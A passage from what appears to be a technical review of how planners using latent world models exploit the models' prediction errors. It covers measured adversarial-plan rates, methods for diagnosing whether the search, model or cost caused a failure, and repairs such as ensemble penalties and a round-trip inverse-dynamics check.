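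They also turned the regret bound into a formula based on measurable properties of a system and tested it on small synthetic examples. The bound held every time, but it was loose. In one system the regret was 0.61 and the bound was 20.5, and in a more nonlinear one the regret was 11.9 and the bound was 564. A developer could not use a bound this loose to predict how badly a particular plan would fail.

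### Early cases

Researchers noticed model exploitation before the current latent planners existed. In *Model-Based Planning with Discrete and Continuous Actions*, Henaff, Whitney and LeCun (2017) used gradient descent to plan moves through small grid mazes. Each move was represented as a vector with a 1 for the chosen direction and 0 for the other three, but during planning, gradient descent could also use blends of the four directions. With an ordinary model, the search ended in blends unlike any training input, for which the model wrongly predicted a large reward. The paper compares these blends to adversarial examples, inputs that make an image classifier confident in a wrong answer. Adding slight noise to the actions during training raised the agent's success rate from 25.6% to 94.0% on 8 × 8 mazes and from 7.8% to 66.4% on 16 × 16 mazes.

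In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of a level from the video game Doom, where the player has to dodge fireballs for as long as possible. In early experiments, the policy found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. The evolutionary method used for training found these exploits by sampling policies, without using gradients.

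Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how random the model's predictions were. With very little randomness, the policy survived for an average of 2,086 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the model. In the real game it averaged 193, slightly fewer than a policy that acted at random. But at this setting the model's monsters never fired, whatever the policy did, so the search did not have to find particular actions that exploited the model's errors. With much more randomness, the policy averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

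In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) described planning as "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". In one example, the task was to control the three valves of a simulated chemical reactor so that production rose from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour while the pressure stayed below 3,000 kilopascals. They trained a model on about half a million steps of normal operation, then used 10,000 gradient steps to plan 300 time steps ahead. The resulting plan changed the valve settings abruptly. When run in the simulator, it broke the pressure limit, and the outcome was far from the model's prediction.

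Their remedy was to penalize unfamiliar plans. They trained a second network, a denoising autoencoder, to remove noise from short stretches of past states and actions. It does this poorly for stretches unlike its training data, so its error can measure unfamiliarity. When they added this error to the cost, the plan brought the reactor to its targets in about ten simulated hours, and the actual outcomes stayed close to the predicted ones. But the penalty also discourages an agent that is still learning from trying anything new. In Half-cheetah, a simulated running task, the agent learned quickly but stopped improving after about ten episodes.

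### Adversarial plans in released world models

These examples showed that exploitation could happen, but not how often it happens in current latent planners. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this with world models that other researchers had released. They ran CEM for 30 rounds, with 300 candidates and 30 elites per round. After every round, they executed the current mean plan in the simulator from the starting state and recorded whether it solved the problem. Each plan covered 25 moves, with no replanning.

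On the Wall task with DINO-WM, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The median predicted cost kept falling, while the median realized cost rose after round 11. The same pattern was weaker with LeWorldModel, where success fell from a peak of 68% to 64% on the cube task and from 80% to 77% on the two-room task. Across the three tasks, the search lowered the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200.

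Tripling the number of candidates per round changed final success from 39% to 45% on Wall and from 64% to 59% on Cube, but neither change was statistically significant. Extra rounds can do more damage than extra candidates because each round starts from the result of the last, so errors in the same direction add up.

Tian and colleagues define a planner's adversarial rate as the percentage of problems that the final plan fails, among those solved by the plan from at least one round. On Wall, at least one round solved 122 of the 148 problems, and the final plan failed 64 of those 122, a rate of 52%. The table gives the rate for all thirteen combinations they tested, with the numbers of lost and solved problems in brackets. JEPA-WM is the model that Terver and colleagues released.

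| Task | World model | Adversarial rate with CEM | Adversarial rate with MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
| Reacher | LeWorldModel | 47% (64 of 137) | not tested |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| Two rooms | LeWorldModel | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
| Push-T | LeWorldModel | 8% (15 of 178) | not tested |
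| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 6% (3 of 48) | not tested |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 46) | not tested |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 50) | not tested |

The rate depends on the combination of model, task and planner. With the same model and search method, it was 52% on Wall and zero on Push-T and PointMaze. MPPI lost far more problems than CEM on Wall, but about as many on Cube and in the two-room task. The highest rates are probably not typical, because mislabeled positions in the Wall training data caused DINO-WM to underestimate movement. But a different model had a rate of 47% on another task, Reacher.

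The measure has two weaknesses. Each problem has 30 chances to count as solved, so a problem whose plan stays near the success threshold can count as solved and then lost without the plan getting noticeably worse. This could explain some of the rates below 10%, but not the large rise in realized cost on Wall. The rate also excludes problems that no round solved, so a search that goes wrong from the first round does not raise it.

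Tian and colleagues also measured directly how much of a predicted advantage was real. On Wall, they executed 50 candidates from a round and compared their predicted and realized costs. At round 10, an average of 85% of the predicted difference between two candidates was real. At round 20, the average was 44%, so errors accounted for more than half of the advantage CEM was using to select candidates. A positive share should still mean slow progress, but success was falling by then. The average may combine problems where the search was still improving the plan with problems where candidates with lower predicted costs already had higher realized costs.

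Much of this is hard to see when the agent replans. The standard evaluation on Wall stops each search after ten rounds, just before the decline, and lets the agent plan again from where it ends up. With this setup, CEM solved 88% of the problems with its first two plans. Most published results for latent planners are success rates with replanning, so they do not measure how often a single search ends in an adversarial plan.

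### Why adversarial plans are hard to recognize

An obvious way to detect adversarial plans is to check whether they give the model inputs unlike its training data. Tian and colleagues tested whether various scores could do this on problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round, by separating later plans that failed from those that still succeeded. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

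| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The novelty scores do badly because the search selects plans whose predicted final state resembles the goal image. The goal image is an ordinary picture, so the predicted state looks realistic even when the planned actions would not lead to it. On Wall, the predicted final states of all but one of the adversarial plans were as close to the training data as a real image is, and on Cube this was true of 95%.

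Search may exploit unfamiliar combinations of a state and a sequence of actions, even if the actions and the predicted states all look normal on their own. This would complicate the account of You and colleagues, who attribute exploitation to states outside the training data. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions were outside the training range, and the adversarial rate stayed at 16% when Tian and colleagues restricted every action to that range. On Wall, the same restriction lowered the rate from 52% to 37%, which suggests that many of the adversarial plans there relied on oversized actions. In the two-room task, the rate fell from 7% to 1%, but overall success fell from 77% to 70%.

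The planned actions contain more usable information when another network compares them with the predicted states. Tian and colleagues' repair method, the round-trip check, uses this comparison.

### Gradient descent compared with sampling

Agrawal and colleagues came to a more favorable conclusion about CEM, that sampling seems more robust to model error than gradient descent. They tracked the model-simulator gap (realized cost minus predicted cost) during planning on 50 PointMaze problems, in which a ball has to reach a point in a maze. With gradient descent, the predicted cost fell but the realized cost did not, so the gap kept growing. With CEM, both costs fell together and there was practically no gap.

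Tian and colleagues' results are consistent with this measurement. They also tested CEM on PointMaze with DINO-WM, using the same 300 candidates, 30 elites and 30 rounds, and CEM lost none of the 50 problems it had solved. But it lost more than half on Wall with the same model and settings, so the absence of a gap on PointMaze is weak evidence about CEM on other tasks. Tian and colleagues did not test gradient descent, and Agrawal and colleagues reported the gap only for PointMaze, so it is unclear how the two methods would compare on Wall.

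Agrawal and colleagues suggest two reasons why gradient descent is more vulnerable. Following a gradient may lead the planner out of the training data into states where the model is wrong. Or the predicted cost may be a rough function of the actions, with local minima that do not exist in reality, since training a model to predict the next state does nothing to make its gradients smooth. Their evidence favors the second explanation, because adversarial fine-tuning, which smoothed the predicted cost, reduced the gap, while further training on the planner's own trajectories, with the outcomes corrected by the simulator, did not.

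The number of dimensions may matter too. Suppose that a small shift in any one of a plan's $D$ numbers changes the model's error by $\varepsilon$, up or down depending on the direction. A gradient step can shift every number in the direction that lowers the predicted cost, gaining $D\varepsilon$ in total. A random candidate shifts about half of them the wrong way, and the best of 300 candidates gains about $2.9\sqrt{D}\,\varepsilon$. For a Wall plan with 50 numbers, the gradient step gains 50$\varepsilon$ and sampling gains 20$\varepsilon$. For the reactor plan, which has 900 numbers, the gains are 900$\varepsilon$ and 86$\varepsilon$. Real improvements add up in the same way, so gradient descent also makes faster progress at first and takes fewer steps to reach the point where mostly errors are left to exploit.

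The motor-control experiments of Boney and colleagues fit this pattern. On Cartpole, where each action is a single number, neither CEM nor the gradient optimizer Adam noticeably exploited the model. On Half-cheetah, where each action has six numbers, both did, and Adam did so much more. Cartpole is also easier to predict, so the number of action dimensions may not be the only cause of the difference. When the agent replanned after every action on Half-cheetah, CEM achieved an average return of 10,955, while Adam's plans drove the simulator into unstable states and produced no usable score. With the penalty for unfamiliar plans, Adam reached 12,796 and CEM 12,967. CEM's improvement is uncertain because the returns varied by about 3,000 between runs.

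In these experiments, replanning made exploitation worse. Each new search started from the previous plan (a warm start), so the optimizer in effect spent many more iterations on each action. Replanning reduced exploitation on Wall, where searches were short and the planner received a new starting image after each plan. A planner that uses warm starts gets corrected information about its current state, but it can carry over a plan that already exploits the model.

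## Finding which part caused a failed plan

A success rate measures the search, the world model and the cost together, so it does not show which of them caused a failure. The right repair depends on the cause. A longer search helps if the planner never tried a good plan, but can do harm if the model underestimates the cost of bad plans. A developer with a simulator can tell these causes apart by replacing one part at a time and checking whether the planner then succeeds.

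### Three substitutions

The procedure needs at least one plan that reaches the goal. Recordings are a convenient source. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, replayed 30-step stretches of Push-T demonstrations in the simulator and used each final image as a goal, so the recorded actions were a known solution. With such a plan, a developer can run three tests:

1. Score the known solution with the planner's own model and cost. If its predicted cost is lower than that of every plan the search tried, the search failed, because the planner would have picked the solution if it had come across it.
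2. Replace the learned dynamics with the simulator and keep the cost. The planner now ranks the candidates by their realized cost. If success returns, the model was at fault.
3. Replace the cost with the true distance to the goal, such as the distance of an object from its target. If success returns, the cost was at fault. While the learned model is still in place, this test also needs a small network that reads positions from predicted latent states.

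### A worked example with two faults

In the earlier cup example, a robot hand has to carry a cup 30 cm to the right. The planner looks six steps ahead and minimizes $16(x-3)^2 + (y-3)^2$, where $x$ is the hand's position and $y$ is the cup's, both in units of 10 cm. Suppose a third plan is available, a hasty grasp that takes one step instead of two. The model predicts that the cup moves with the hand, but in reality the fingers miss it.

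| Plan | Predicted cost | Realized cost | Cup's predicted distance from target | Cup's real distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move without the cup | 9 | 9 | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| Hasty grasp, then move | 4.25 | 13 | 5 cm | 30 cm |
| Careful grasp, then carry | 17 | 17 | 10 cm | 10 cm |

The planner picks the plan with the lowest number in the column it uses. With the learned model and the original cost, it picks the hasty grasp, and the cup stays behind. The careful grasp has a much higher predicted cost, so a more thorough search would not have helped. With the simulator and the original cost, the planner moves the hand without the cup. With the learned model and the cup's distance, it picks the hasty grasp again. It picks the careful grasp only when both the model and the cost are correct, and a second round of planning can then finish the carry.

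If the model and the cost are both faulty, a developer who replaces only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither is at fault. Success after a replacement is good evidence that the replaced part was at fault, but continued failure rules that part out only if everything else works. It is safer to start with all the replacements in place (the simulator, the true distance, and the known solution among the candidates) and then put the planner's own parts back one at a time. If planning fails even with all the replacements, the horizon may be too short for a distance to measure progress, as Alrasheed and colleagues found with distant targets.

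The example also shows why the search test needs a plan that works. If the search had tried only the empty-handed plan, it would have missed the minimum, because the hasty grasp has a lower predicted cost. But finding the minimum would not have moved the cup.

### What the tests found

Jia and colleagues ran the search test on 64 Push-T problems with DINO-WM. Of the 900 candidates they saved from the CEM search, the one with the lowest predicted cost failed on 20 problems. In 17 of these, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 900 candidates. They also executed the candidates, and choosing perfectly among them would have solved only the other three problems. Most of these failures therefore came from the search.

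On Meta-World, the known solution never had a lower predicted cost than CEM's best candidate. Either the model or the cost could explain this, so Jia and colleagues applied the same cost to the simulator's images. There, the cost separated successful plans from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.94. When they applied it to the model's predictions, the AUROC was 0.54, close to chance, so the model was the main problem.

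The diagnosis also predicted which repair would work. Adding action sequences from similar demonstrations to CEM's final candidates raised the number of Push-T problems solved from 62 to 78 out of 96. It had little effect on Meta-World, where the model also evaluated the added candidates incorrectly. A diagnosis applies only to the setting tested. When goals were twice as far away, half of DINO-WM's Push-T failures no longer met the criterion for a search failure.

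Better dynamics do not help much when the search is the weak part. *IMWM* (2026) describes a test on two tasks that replaced the learned dynamics with the simulator but kept the same latent cost and CEM search size. Success barely improved, and on one task it was lower than with the learned model.

A developer without known solutions can change the search while keeping the model and cost fixed. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, using three families of released models that take actions in blocks of five. In the Push-T training data, the five actions in a block are usually similar, and the block averages have a standard deviation of 0.89. Standard CEM draws the five actions independently, so they partly cancel and their average has a standard deviation of only 0.45. Yin and colleagues instead drew one action per block and repeated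 it five times. With the same models, costs and number of rollouts, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes.

The original search was therefore responsible for at least 55% of the failures, or at least 38% at 95% confidence. Yin and colleagues count a failure as search error whenever another planner could avoid it with the same model, cost and computation. This includes failures where the search chose a plan that exploited the model, as well as those where it missed a good plan.

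*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) describes a clear case of a faulty cost. A reproduction of LeWorldModel reached 94% of goals 25 steps away in a two-room task, but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Its predictions were still good 75 steps ahead, with an error 19% as large as the error from assuming that nothing moved. But the latent distance to the goal stopped growing when the real distance reached about 80 units and shrank beyond 120, so moving away from a distant goal could lower the cost. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started.

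Singh kept the model and search but replaced the cost with the distance between positions decoded from the same latent states. Success on the distant goals rose to 88%. A learned estimate of the number of steps to the goal raised it to 98%.

With the original LeWorldModel weights, the decoded-position cost raised success from 14% to 70%, but the learned step estimate reached only 34%. This model's predicted states differed more from the encodings of real images, which made the learned estimate less reliable. A replacement cost can therefore fail because of errors in the world model.

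### Comparing rankings of plans

CEM uses only the order of the predicted costs, so one way to test them is to check whether they rank plans in the same order as the plans' real outcomes. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) propose two such measures in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*. For Plan-Real Spearman, they draw 64 random plans from one starting point, compute each plan's predicted cost, and execute it in the simulator to measure its true distance from the goal. They then compute the Spearman correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, and average it over 30 start-goal pairs. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means reversed rankings. For the three plans in the cup example, the correlation between predicted cost and the cup's real distance is −0.87.

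CEM-stage Spearman is the same correlation computed at three points in a CEM search: among the random plans at the start, among the candidates halfway through, and among the final elites. The table gives results on Push-T for three models after brief training. The second model also learned to predict the action between two consecutive latent states. The third, DA-LeWM, learned to do that and to predict the next action from the current state and the goal.

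| Model | Plan-Real | CEM start | CEM halfway | Final elites | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 49% |
| With action prediction | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.26 | −0.09 | 64% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 93% |

Plan-Real Spearman distinguishes the first model from the other two, but it doesn't reflect the large difference in success between the second and the third. It also fails when most random plans have the same outcome, because there are almost no differences to rank. On the cube task, as many as 63 of 64 random plans left the cube in the same place.

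A low Plan-Real value could come from wrong predictions or from a poor cost. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) isolates the predictions by comparing predicted cost with realized cost, using the same encoder for both. It tests two models on a version of Push-T with 24 visual styles. The rank correlation between the two costs was 0.15 to 0.17 for a plain model, which succeeded in 9% of trials, and 0.40 to 0.41 for a model trained to make actions predictable, which succeeded in 77%. The overlap between the tenth of plans with the lowest predicted cost and the tenth with the lowest realized cost was 15% to 17% for the plain model and 26% to 28% for the other, compared with 10% by chance.

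These two costs can agree closely even when both are wrong. For example, if the encoder doesn't represent the block, neither cost reflects it. Comparing realized cost with true distance would reveal that problem, because that comparison doesn't involve the predictor.

### Why agreement disappears among the cheapest plans

The rankings can agree well on random plans and hardly at all among the elites, even if the model is equally accurate on both, because the elites differ less from one another. If real costs have a standard deviation of $s$ and the model's independent errors have a standard deviation of $e$, the correlation between predicted and real cost is

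$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

With an error spread of 2, the correlation is 0.98 when the real costs have a spread of 10, 0.45 when they have a spread of 1, and 0.10 when they have a spread of 0.2.

Selection lowers the correlation further because CEM picks elites for their low predicted costs, which then cover a narrow range. If costs and errors are Gaussian, keeping the 30 plans with the lowest predicted costs out of 300 reduces a correlation of 0.40 to about 0.18 in one step.

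Wang and colleagues derive a condition under which two plans must keep their correct order. Suppose that the encoder turns a real distance $c$ into a latent distance between $\mu c$ and $Lc$, and that prediction error changes this latent distance by at most $\varepsilon$. A plan with real cost $c_i$ is certain to rank ahead of one with a higher real cost $c_j$ if

$$\mu c_j - \varepsilon > L c_i + \varepsilon$$

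With $\mu = 1$, $L = 1.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, plans with real costs of 10 and 20 keep their order, because 19.5 is greater than 15.5. Plans with real costs of 1 and 2 may swap, because 1.5 is less than 2.

A correlation near zero among the elites therefore matters little if all of them would succeed, which may explain how DA-LeWM reached 93%. If some would fail, the planner cannot reliably tell which. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *D-JEPA*, call such errors among the last few candidates a decision-local prediction gap. Executing the elites and counting how many succeed would show which case applies.

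### Validation loss and planning success

Computing validation loss, the average prediction error on held-out recordings, takes much less computation than executing plans, but it doesn't reliably predict success. Three Push-T models trained by You and colleagues had nearly the same loss but different success rates, averaging 85%. Three other models, trained on multi-step rollouts, had the same one-step error of about 0.010 but averaged 91%. One weak model among the first three accounts for part of that difference.

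Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, found loss more informative on a cube task, where the rank correlation between low loss and success was 0.50. Success had a stronger rank correlation, 0.81, with how accurately a small network could recover an action from the encoded real images before and after it. A score based mainly on this accuracy identified the better of two models 83% of the time, and 99% when their success rates differed by more than five percentage points. But Chen and colleagues had tuned the score on the same models. When they tuned it on LeWorldModel variants and used it to compare those with DINO-WM models, it identified the better model 69% of the time.

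Lowering the predictor's loss cannot help much when something else limits the planner. Alrasheed and colleagues made a predictor 81 times larger, which improved its validation loss. They then measured how far away a target could be with the model still ranking the next five steps of an expert demonstration in the best tenth when compared with 100 random sequences. The larger predictor did not extend this range, but rollouts that reached the target extended it from ten steps to at least twenty.

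Singh's results on the distant goals also show no simple relationship between one-step accuracy and success. The model with the largest one-step error had the highest success rate, 80%, while the most accurate model reached 26% and one in between reached 14%. Success did not consistently fall as accuracy rose, although Singh describes it that way, and each result comes from a single training run.

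One reason for the mismatch is that validation loss includes errors that do not affect the choice between plans. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in predicted final states into a part shared by all candidate plans from the same start and a part that differs between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 model-task combinations. In six of those 14, correcting only the differing part improved the ranking of plans more than correcting only the shared part, even though it left a larger total error.

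An error shared by all the predicted states can still change which one looks closest to the goal. Suppose two plans end at positions 1 and 3 and the goal is at 2.5. The second plan is better, but if the model adds 1 to both positions, it predicts 2 and 4, and the first plan looks better. When Min and colleagues executed the selected actions in a separate test with LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part of the error worked better on Push-T and on one version of Reacher.

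Validation loss also measures error only on recorded actions, while the planner compares them with alternatives. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched near recorded actions for alternatives that the model predicted would match the recorded outcome more closely. Executing these alternatives took the system farther from that outcome. A planner with the recorded outcome as its goal would therefore choose the wrong action, even if the model's error on the recorded action was small.

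### The mislabeled Wall data

Tian and colleagues traced the high adversarial rate of DINO-WM on Wall to a mistake in its training data. The data pair each image of the dot with a stored position. One unit of action moves the dot two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half the true change in position for each action. Its validation loss was normal, presumably because the held-out recordings contained the same mistake.

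The search can then choose actions twice as large as needed, as in the earlier example of a model that halves every movement. These actions take the dot past the goal or into a wall. CEM's adversarial plans did use actions that were too large.

Tian and colleagues then corrected the positions, fine-tuned the model and ran the same search without replanning.

| Model | Success of the final plan | Adversarial rate |
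|---|---|---|
| Released model | 39% | 52% |
| Fine-tuned on positions corrected with the simulator | 82% | 5% |
| Fine-tuned on positions read from the images | 85% | 3% |

On a set of 50 problems, the same fine-tuning reached 42% with the original labels and 84% with corrected ones, so the extra training does not explain the improvement. The search and the cost formula stayed the same, so the fault was in the model and came from its training data. Comparing the movement in a few images with the stored positions would have revealed the mistake before training. Tian and colleagues' round-trip check, which does not change the labels, reached 76%.

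Two other studies attribute most Wall failures to the search. Yin and colleagues reduced DINO-WM's failures on Wall from 13 to 2 in 150 episodes by sampling actions in a new way, with replanning and no change to the model. This result is compatible with a labeling mistake, because an adversarial plan requires both a model that underestimates the plan's cost and a search that selects it, so changing either one can prevent the failure. The shares of failures that studies attribute to the model and to the search can therefore add up to more than 100%.

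The result of Jia and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the labeling mistake. They wrote a plan that takes the dot through the door, and in 19 of 25 failures its predicted cost was lower than CEM's lowest-cost final candidate. A model that halves every movement should assign a high cost to a correct plan. Differences between trained models may explain the discrepancy, since CEM's adversarial rate on Wall was 52% with DINO-WM but 14% with JEPA-WM.

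## Keeping plans where the model is reliable

When a planner exploits errors in its world model, a developer can restrict the search, add to the cost a penalty for doubtful plans, retrain the model, or make the agent replan more often. Restrictions and penalties steer the search around the model's errors without correcting them. Retraining tries to remove the errors, and replanning limits how long the agent follows a bad plan. Several of these fixes raise success on some tasks and lower it on others, so a developer needs to check whether a planner has the problem before trying to fix it.

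### Restricting the search

The simplest restriction is to limit the size of each action. On the real robot arm, V-JEPA 2-AC's planner considers only actions that move the hand by up to about 13 cm, because larger movements are unusual in the model's training data. The limit does little harm there, since the robot replans after every action and can make a 30 cm reach in three or more steps.

Tian and colleagues applied a similar limit to CEM by clipping every sampled action to the range of the training data. On Wall, where many adversarial plans used oversized actions, the success rate of a single plan rose from 39% to 52%. But it fell from 64% to 61% on Cube, where most adversarial plans combine ordinary actions in a way that the model mispredicts. The success rate also fell in the two-room task, even though clipping almost eliminated adversarial plans there, so CEM must have found fewer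 good plans. The reported rates imply that CEM solved about 71% of the problems in at least one round with clipping and 83% without it. One possible reason is that clipping moves every oversized sample to the limit, which makes the samples less varied.

Early stopping limits how long the search runs. Tian and colleagues chose the best round for each task on a separate set of about 50 problems. Stopping there solved 56% of the problems on Wall and 68% on Cube, and made no difference in the two-room task. It also saves computation. However, the developer has to execute plans to find the right round, since the predicted cost keeps falling after the plans get worse. One stopping point can't suit every problem. On Wall, the search found a working plan at some round for 82% of the problems, but no single round solved more than 56%.

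Planners that use a learned value function need a different restriction. At the end of each rollout, TD-MPC2 adds an estimate of all future reward, and overestimating it has the same effect as underestimating a cost. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these estimates with the returns that TD-MPC2's policy achieved. The estimates were too high by 15% for a one-legged robot that has to stand, 231% for a trotting robot dog, and 2,159% for a running humanoid.

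They trace the problem to a mismatch in the training data. The planner chooses the actions that the agent executes, but the value network estimates the return of the policy, which may choose differently. If the network overestimates the value of an action that the policy would choose but the planner would not, the agent rarely tries it, so the error persists.

Lin and colleagues therefore keep the policy close to the planner's recorded choices. The policy learns to maximize

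$$Q(s, a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + \beta \log \mu(a \mid s)$$

where $Q$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in state $s$. The second term favors varied actions. In the third, $\mu(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the planner gave to the action when it collected the data, so the policy loses score for actions that the planner would hardly ever choose. The search itself stays free. An earlier method constrained the planner instead, and Lin and colleagues argue that this hampers exploration.

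The constraint more than doubled average return on a set of humanoid tasks and brought the value estimates much closer to the real returns. On seven tasks with simpler bodies, it improved average return only slightly. It takes fewer than ten lines of code and no extra computation. But applying it from the start sometimes prevented the agent from learning, so Lin and colleagues apply it only after the value estimates pass a threshold. The method also needs rewards, so it doesn't directly apply to planners that have only a goal image.

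### Penalizing doubtful plans

A penalty keeps every plan available but raises the cost of those that the model has probably mispredicted. Disagreement between separately trained models is one sign of a misprediction. PETS, a planner from 2018, runs CEM with an ensemble of models and averages their predictions. Two methods from 2020, which train policies on fixed datasets, use uncertainty more directly. MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward, and MOReL ends a simulated trajectory with a large negative reward when its models disagree too much.

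Tian and colleagues tried an ensemble penalty on Wall, using the released DINO-WM predictor and four retrained ones. Success rose from 39% to 61%, but the method requires training four more predictors and doing about five times as much prediction for every candidate. Disagreement among the predictors also can't reveal an error they all share. If all five learned from the same mislabeled positions, they would give the same wrong distance, which may explain why many failures remained.

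Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, evaluate the end of the plan in a second way. Their planner, LEAP, includes a small decoder $d$ that reads measurements such as object positions from a latent state. It minimizes

$$\lVert \hat z_{H+1} - z_g \rVert^2 + \frac{10}{2n} \sum_{t=H}^{H+1} \lVert d(\hat z_t) - y_g \rVert^2$$

where $y_g$ is the list of $n$ measurements that describe the goal. The last two predicted states have to match the goal's measurements, and the final one also has to resemble the goal image.

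On four tasks with LeWorldModel, LEAP succeeded in 94.8% of trials and CEM in 77.5%. The largest gain was on Cube, from 62% to 100%. Most of the improvement comes from starting with actions proposed by a network trained on expert trajectories and refining them by following gradients. In a smaller test, these parts alone raised average success from 77.0% to 91.0%, and adding the new cost term raised it to 96.5%. The term can also reduce success if its weight is poorly chosen. On Reacher, success fell to 68% with a weight of 1 or 3 instead of 10, below the 86% that the planner reached without the term.

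LEAP adds only 0.08 seconds of planning per trial, but it requires expert actions, a trained decoder and a numerical description of every goal. It also corrects errors in the cost more than errors in the model. In the cup example, the decoder would rule out the plan that leaves the cup behind but not the hasty grasp, because its measurements come from the model's wrong prediction.

Another penalty, proposed in *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026), compares the predicted states with the planned actions. An inverse-dynamics network takes two consecutive latent states and estimates which action led from one to the other. If its estimate differs from the planned action, the world model has probably predicted a transition that the action would not cause. ACID adds this difference to the cost at every step, with a weight that adapts to the scale of the cost. Seo and colleagues report that ACID improves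 planning with four world models on six tasks, and that it matches the ordinary planner's accuracy with much less computation.

### The round-trip check

ACID compares individual actions, but many latent world models predict only one state for every block of five actions. Suppose a dot moves 5 units to the right during one block. It may have made five moves of 1, or moves of 2, 0, 2, 0 and 1. The states before and after the block look the same in both cases, so no network can recover the five moves from them. A network trained on squared error would estimate the average, say 1 for each move. The uneven plan would get a penalty of $1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4$, even if the model had predicted its outcome perfectly.

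The sum of the moves is 5 in both cases, and it can be worked out from the two states. Tian and colleagues therefore train their network to estimate only the sum. In the two-room task, this network explained 96% of the variation in the sums, whereas a network trained to estimate single actions did no better than guessing their average. Making the second network more than twenty times larger hardly helped.

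Their repair, the round-trip check, works as follows:

1. Before planning, train a small network $g$ on pairs of real encoded images to estimate the sum of the actions between them.
2. During the search, roll out each candidate as usual and apply $g$ to every pair of consecutive predicted states.
3. Compute how far these estimates are from the sums $s(a_t)$ of the planned blocks:

$$r = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \rVert^2$$

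4. Rank the candidates by predicted cost plus a penalty:

$$\tilde C = \hat C + \beta\, \frac{\sigma(\hat C)}{\sigma(r)}\, r$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current round. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty varies as much between candidates as the predicted cost does, regardless of their scales.

The earlier example of a model that halves every movement shows how this can help. The dot has to move 2 units, and the plan is a single number $a$. The network $g$ has learned from real transitions, so when the model predicts a movement of $a/2$, $g$ estimates an action of $a/2$. The squared difference between this estimate and the planned action $a$ is $r = (a/2)^2$. In the table, $r$ is added to the predicted cost with a fixed weight of 1.

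| Action $a$ | Predicted cost | Mismatch $r$ | Total | Realized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The total is lowest at the correct action, 2, even though the model is as wrong as before. A weight of 1 happens to be exactly right in this example. The search would end at 2.67 with a weight of 0.5, and at 1.33, short of the goal, with a weight of 2.

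The next table gives the percentage of the same problems that CEM solved with a single plan under each repair that Tian and colleagues tested. The row for single actions uses ACID's target and weights with Tian and colleagues' own network.

| Repair | Wall | Cube | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 64 | 77 |
| Clipped actions | 52 | 61 | 70 |
| Early stopping | 56 | 68 | 77 |
| Ensemble penalty | 61 | not tested | not tested |
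| Inverse-dynamics penalty on single actions | 64 | 71 | 78 |
| Round-trip check | 76 | 79 | 81 |

The penalty's weight $\beta$ matters less when the penalty compares sums rather than single actions. On Wall, raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1 lowered success from 64% to 52% with single actions but raised it from 72% to 76% with sums.

The check takes little compute and leaves the world model unchanged. The extra network trains in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, and adds 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time, respectively. The developer also has to choose $\beta$, which Tian and colleagues did by executing plans for about 50 separate problems per task.

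The check reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. On Wall, it cut CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. But when Tian and colleagues increased the number of rounds from 30 to 60, success with the check dropped from 76% to 65%. A long enough search can apparently find plans that exploit the model and still have a low penalty.

The benefit also depends on the planner. On Wall with JEPA-WM, the check raised MPPI's success rate from 56% to 94% and CEM's from 71% to 75%. With DINO-WM on the same task, MPPI's rose from 24% to 55%. The gain was small on Reacher, from 37% to 41%, where the actions are joint torques whose effects don't simply add up over a block.

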